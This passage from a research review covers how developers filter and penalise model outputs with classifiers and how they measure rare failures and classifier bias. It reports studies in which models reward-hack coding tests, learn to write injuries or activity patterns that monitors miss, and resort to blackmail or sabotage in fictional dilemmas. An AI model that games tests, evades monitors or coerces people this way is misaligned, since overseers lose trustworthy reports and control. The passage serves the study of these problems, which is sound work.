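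They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's clean examples. GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, hacked less often. But all of these models hacked more when trained without the instruction than with it.

The researchers think training reinforced the reasoning as well as the code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the clean examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a special case for the wrong test and then wrote the correct function. A story generator could pass a filter in the same way if it wrote out a plan for how Mara's brother might fall, then left him unhurt in the story. If the developer trained on the plan as well as the story, the training would reinforce planning injuries.

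How the team selected examples might also explain the result. If filtering removes the problems best suited to hacking, the remaining examples show a model talking about hacks on problems where hacks don't fit. Drawing ten answers per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model hacked a problem 60% of the time, all ten answers would be hacks in only about 6 cases in 1,000.

A model's text may also carry hidden traces of its tendencies that another copy of the same model can pick up in training, even when the text looks harmless. The results on other models show that this can't be the only cause, but it may have contributed because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

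The obvious control would be to train on the code alone. If hacking still rose, the written reasoning could not be the cause. The researchers agreed this control would be valuable, but their results don't include it.

The experiment shows that a model can still learn bad behaviour from the examples left after screening, even when the labels on results are perfect. It is not direct evidence against ordinary screening, which uses the same prompt for writing the answers and training on them. When the experiment kept the prompt the same, the clean examples had the effect that supporters of screening would expect.

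### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that request when people use the model. Because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way without the request. The developer doesn't have to flag any answers to use this method.

In the *Steering RL Training* benchmark, this gave modest and inconsistent protection. Once the researchers removed the prompt, the model hacked little in some runs and almost always in others. The most protective prompt, which explained the loophole and told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests, also damaged the model's coding the most. The researchers note that Anthropic had more success when training a larger model, but Anthropic was trying to stop hacking from spreading into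 other kinds of misbehaviour, which the benchmark didn't measure.

Another method that needs no flags restricts how training changes the way the model represents the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, but not to its answers. On three tasks, the penalty kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

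Developers can also remove the loophole. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* favours using evidence of hacking to repair the training task, because signals from a monitor may be too fragile to train against. This makes sense for a programming task, where one line of code could protect the real tests. When the reward comes from a classifier trained to judge stories, the loophole is in the classifier, and repairing it takes new labels, as in Ye and Benton's experiments.

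### Planted traits

The coding studies deal with one kind of cheating. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of suppressing five traits of style and manner in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and working goblins into answers. The researchers planted each trait by rewriting 5% of the fine-tuning examples to show it. They then added pairs of answers for another 5% of prompts, with the preferred answer showing the trait, and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

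They tried four methods during this last stage:

- Token filtering, a form of screening, leaves out the words that a classifier links to the trait.
- Reward shaping, a form of penalty, replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is the classifier's score for the trait and λ sets the strength.
- Steering shifts the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the model has less to learn from examples that show it.
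- Inoculation prompting asks for the trait in the prompt.

All four methods could reduce the traits, but token filtering was less reliable for broad ones such as overconfidence. Goblins are easy to filter because they depend on particular words, but overconfidence can run through a whole answer, so deleting its most obvious words leaves much of it behind. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent results in a later test on formatting habits such as bold text and emoji, which are also easy to locate.

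An injury that the reader has to infer is more like overconfidence than like a goblin.

The planted traits are not a fair test of dropping whole answers, because a good classifier would simply remove the 5% that the researchers had added. The model also trained on a fixed set of answers, so it could not find new ones that the classifier would miss. The main argument against a penalty therefore doesn't apply here, and reward shaping may look safer than it would in reinforcement learning.

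### Teaching the reasons

Developers usually want good behaviour to carry over to situations that their training data doesn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how far filtered examples achieve this. The tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage, and it did so 22% of the time.

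They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples from similar dilemmas, after filtering out every one in which it misbehaved. This only reduced the rate to 15%, even though the training cases closely resembled the test.

The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples, which led it to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation more often. They filtered these examples in the same way and removed the instructions before training. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

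Azarbal and colleagues had used much the same procedure and got the opposite result. In both experiments, a model wrote answers under special instructions, a filter kept only the good ones, and another round of training followed without the instructions. Hacking increased when the instructions had encouraged it, while misbehaviour decreased when they had encouraged ethical reasoning. This fits the view that training reinforces the reasoning in an answer along with its result, although neither experiment separated the effects of the two.

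Another drawback of training on cases like the test was that it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so a developer could easily believe that the problem was solved. The best data looked quite different from the test and showed the model advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on an audit.

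Misbehaviour stayed at 19% without the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's written principles. A filter can't make up for lower-quality advice, because it can only choose among the answers the model has written.

The figures above come from fine-tuning without penalties, mainly on one company's models. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

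### When each choice is better supported

Penalising flagged answers is better supported than discarding them when the monitor catches most bad answers, rarely flags good ones and makes errors that are hard to predict. The penalty has to be large enough that hacking earns less reward on average than an honest attempt. The developer also has to check that the model hasn't started to fail on purpose or write dull, safe answers. The best example is the biography task, where a penalty from a strong and sensitive grader removed nearly all the hacking.

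Discarding flagged answers is better supported than penalising them when the monitor is a probe on the model being trained, because a penalty can teach the model to change the activity that the probe measures. Discarding is also the gentler choice when false alarms are common and the developer cares most about preserving the model's abilities. It becomes risky when the monitor flags a large share of the answers. If the goal is to teach a general disposition, better examples that include good reasons probably matter more than whether flagged answers are discarded or penalised.

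For stories without injuries, the choice between discarding and penalising matters most on prompts like the fall from the ladder, where the classifier in the earlier example accepts fewer than one draft in 100. Suppose it accepts one draft in a group of 16. If the 15 flagged drafts are discarded, the accepted one has nothing to be compared with, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If they are instead penalised by scoring them 0 and the accepted draft 1, the accepted draft gets an update of +3.87 and each flagged draft gets −0.26.

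But about 12% of the drafts accepted on that prompt describe injuries that the classifier missed. In those groups, every draft contains an injury, and the penalty makes the model more likely to write the kind that the classifier doesn't detect. Groups with a single accepted draft are rare enough that a developer could have people read that draft before the model trains on it.

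## Whether the scores measure what people care about

Developers also read a model's outputs to check whether a classifier's scores still mean what they did before anyone filtered or trained on them. A score of 0.9 reflects how often people objected to similar texts in the classifier's training data. Once a developer uses the score to select or train a model, the model's outputs differ from those texts, and the same score may correspond to a different share of bad outputs.

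### Toxicity scores after filtering

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) ran into this problem when they tried to stop a 1.4-billion-parameter model from writing toxic language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, they measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. Its score estimates the probability that people would find a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

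They trained versions of the model on web text after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They also filtered outputs with a separate classifier. The system generated up to four drafts and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective API.

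| | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Human annotators agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. At least three of them rated each of 300 continuations per version, and their average rating fell largely in step with the classifier's average score. But they increasingly disagreed with the high scores. After strong filtering, most continuations that the classifier rated as probably toxic were harmless according to the annotators.

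Filtering can make a classifier's flags less reliable even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 90 of those and 9 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If filtering leaves only 2 toxic outputs in 1,000, it flags about 2 of those and 10 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. The classifier probably also does worse on the toxic texts that remain, because a filter removes the obvious ones first.

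Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubted that people would find the model any less toxic as a result.

The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instructions didn't specify whether sarcasm, a quoted insult or rudeness about Nazis should count as toxic.

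### The text that a biased classifier removes

The false alarms had a pattern involving the word "gay". Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter.

A training filter with this bias removes harmless text about minorities, so the model learns less about how to write it. Without filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering raised its prediction error more for text about the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest prediction error before filtering, and filtering raised that error the most.

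Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with dialect. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and tested the results on harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets, and with one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models continued African-American English prompts less well and were especially likely to change the subject.

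The paper traces the bias to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words for those groups with toxicity. The more strongly a developer applies the classifier, the more of this bias the model picks up. Some of the general loss of quality comes instead from training the methods on website comments and testing them on tweets.

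The bias can also distort the evaluation. When Welbl and colleagues gave their most strictly filtered model tweets to continue, Perspective API flagged a continuation as toxic for 22% of African-American prompts and 14% of White-aligned ones. Human annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, though they rated only 100 continuations for each.

Prediction error can miss this kind of loss when the filter acts on outputs. If an output filter accepts every possible text of n tokens with a probability of at least ε, the error per token rises by at most

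> log(1/ε) / n

An output filter can make a subject up to 100 times rarer and still look harmless when measured by error per token. If a filter discards 99% of all passages about women, the error on a 100-token passage rises by at most log(100)/100, or about 0.05 per token. The strictest training filter raised the error by 0.17 even on the least toxic documents.

Both studies used small models and toxicity classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so their figures don't measure how biased current graders are. The cause they identify would still affect a grader of any size that learns from biased labels. Newer classifiers also raise more false alarms on some subjects than on others. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, flagged harmless chemistry questions more than other requests.

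In fan fiction, classifiers may block writing about illness and grief. In the quality test by Ziegler and colleagues, the final classifier rejected all 100 drafts for a story in which someone had just said a friend's grandmother was dead. Another of their classifiers rejected every draft for a passage about eye colour that mentioned disease and injury as possible causes.

### How many outputs a rare failure takes

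A test can also leave the true failure rate uncertain because it contains too few failures. Redwood's final injury classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets, or about 1 in 1,200. The 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. For the classifier that missed three snippets, the interval is about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 280.

Finding no errors at all still leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N samples is

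> (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ exp(−pN)

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent samples is about e^(-pN), which falls to 5% when pN is ln 20, or about 3. After N samples without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

The baseline missed only two snippets, a measured rate of 1 in 1,224. Even if Redwood's final classifier had missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 1 in 816, which is higher than the baseline's measured rate. The test therefore could not have shown that adversarial training helped on ordinary stories. Redwood's attack times avoid this problem, but they measure how hard it is to find a failure on purpose, not how often failures occur.

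The estimated failure rate of the whole filter is even less certain. Ziegler and colleagues estimate a rate of 1 in 45,000 for the final classifier, with a 95% interval from zero to 1 in 18,000. They calculated the interval by resampling their test data, which can't reveal kinds of failure missing from the data, and they warn that it is probably too narrow. Hard prompts are the main worry, because a miss on a prompt where the filter accepts one draft in 100 counts 100 times as much as a miss on a prompt where it accepts every draft. A single miss of the first kind in the test set would have raised the estimate more than tenfold.

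To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million outputs with no failures. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, which requires about 100 million outputs.

Having two people read each of the 3 million outputs would cost $6 million at a dollar per judgement. A language model could grade them for less than a cent each, or under $30,000 in total. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to check, which is manageable.

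The failures that the grader misses are a bigger problem. If it catches only a share s of them, finding none in N outputs shows only that the failure rate is below about

> 3 / (sN)

A grader that catches 90% of failures gives almost the same bound on the failure rate as a perfect one. But the failures left in a filtered system have already got past one classifier. If the grader has similar weaknesses and catches only 1% of them, 3 million apparently clean outputs show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

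### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several groups have tried to estimate rare failures from far fewer outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

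Let p(n) be the probability of producing the behaviour that only one query in n meets or exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, log(−log p(n)) falls linearly with log n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. The method extends this line by assuming the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The predicted chance is therefore about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

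In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The method is useful for planning but too rough to certify a system as safe. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without drawing samples. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their queries when an attack fails.

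Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steer a model to give harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to write it, compared with the steered one. If the steered version of a story generator writes a particular injury one time in 10, and the original writes it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

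They also show that testing each prompt only once can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the risk by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

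Failures may also cluster on a few inputs, as they do for a story filter. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. By sampling the risky versions more often and correcting for the oversampling, they could measure failure rates with up to 156 times fewer attempts. The failures were easy to recognise, though, because every problem had a known answer.

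A failure rate also depends on which prompts people send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. They found that the rates varied substantially with the prompt-generation method, and they warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

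OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared. They used these counts to forecast the rates after the new model's release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. On average, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming the previous release's rates would stay the same, but they did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

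The same graders scored the forecasts and the later conversations. The comparison therefore shows that the method can predict what those graders will report, and any misbehaviour they can't detect is missing from both sets of scores. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### What a preference rate leaves out

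Redwood judged the quality of its filtered writing by a preference rate. A rate of 50% means that filtered and unfiltered sentences win equally often. The two may still differ in quality, because the rate counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one.

Suppose a reader gives every sentence from the original generator 5 out of 10. A new version gets 6 for 60% of its sentences and 0 for the rest. It wins 60% of comparisons with the original, although the average mark has fallen from 5 to 3.6.

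Preferences can also be circular, even for one reader with perfectly consistent tastes. Here are three generators that each write three kinds of story equally often, with the mark the reader would give each kind.

| Generator | Marks |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 |

Generators A, B and C all have an average score of 5. But A beats B in five of nine pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. A developer who replaces A with C, then C with B, then B with A chooses the preferred generator each time but ends up back at A. Small losses can also build up if each new filter is compared only with the one before and has to win just 48% of those comparisons. Redwood avoided both problems by comparing every filter with the same unfiltered generator.

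A filter can also do badly on the hardest prompts with little effect on its average. If it loses every comparison on some share of prompts and wins half on the rest, its overall win rate falls by half that share. With 5,000 prompts and a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, Redwood's filter could have ruined the story on 70 prompts without a clear effect on the result. Ziegler and colleagues counted the dozen or so prompts with no accepted draft as losses, which lowered the final classifier's overall win rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

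A developer could instead group the prompts by how many drafts the filter rejects and report a preference rate for each group. That would take more comparisons, because each group needs enough of them and hard prompts are rare.

### Using a separate judge

A filter's own classifier can't measure how often the filter fails. In the earlier example of the fall from the ladder, the classifier would label none of the accepted sentences as describing an injury, although 12% of them do.

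A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it detects nearly all the injuries the first missed, the developer will learn that the true figure is about 12%. If it misses half of them, perhaps because both classifiers were trained on the same labels, the developer will see 6% and have no way to tell that this is too low. A separate judge matters even more after a model has been trained against a classifier.

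To avoid filtering and measuring with the same classifier, Welbl and colleagues used a separate one for their output filter. For the training filter, however, they used Perspective API, because it best matched how they would measure the results. The drop from 0.87 to 0.41 may therefore overstate the training filter's effect compared with the output filter's 0.31. Even the output filter's result is not fully independent, since both classifiers were trained to recognise toxicity using online comments.

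A separate judge also becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to make a choice. If a developer trains 25 models and keeps the one the judge scores highest, that model may be the best or may just have benefited most from the judge's errors. Redwood avoided this by choosing among its 25 versions of each classifier without using the test snippets.

Using several judges from different companies, as in the rubric experiments, makes shared mistakes less likely but multiplies the amount of grading. Some human judgements are still needed to find what all the judges miss. Even the advantage correlation, which checks whether a grader ranks stories as an expert does, took on the order of 1,000 expert scores.

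Developers can use fewer human labels by choosing which outputs people rate. Welbl and colleagues sampled more continuations from the higher-scoring ranges than random sampling would have, then weighted the ratings to correct for this. This method works well for finding false alarms, but much less well for finding toxic outputs that the classifier scores as safe, because only 105 of each set of 300 continuations (35%) came from the lowest-scoring range. If annotators found nothing toxic among those 105, the true toxicity rate in that range could still be almost 3%, and nearly all of a filtered model's outputs fall there.

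Reading the outputs can also harm annotators. Welbl and colleagues limited the share of texts with high toxicity scores and let annotators switch to other work. Even so, 62% of annotators said at least once that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.
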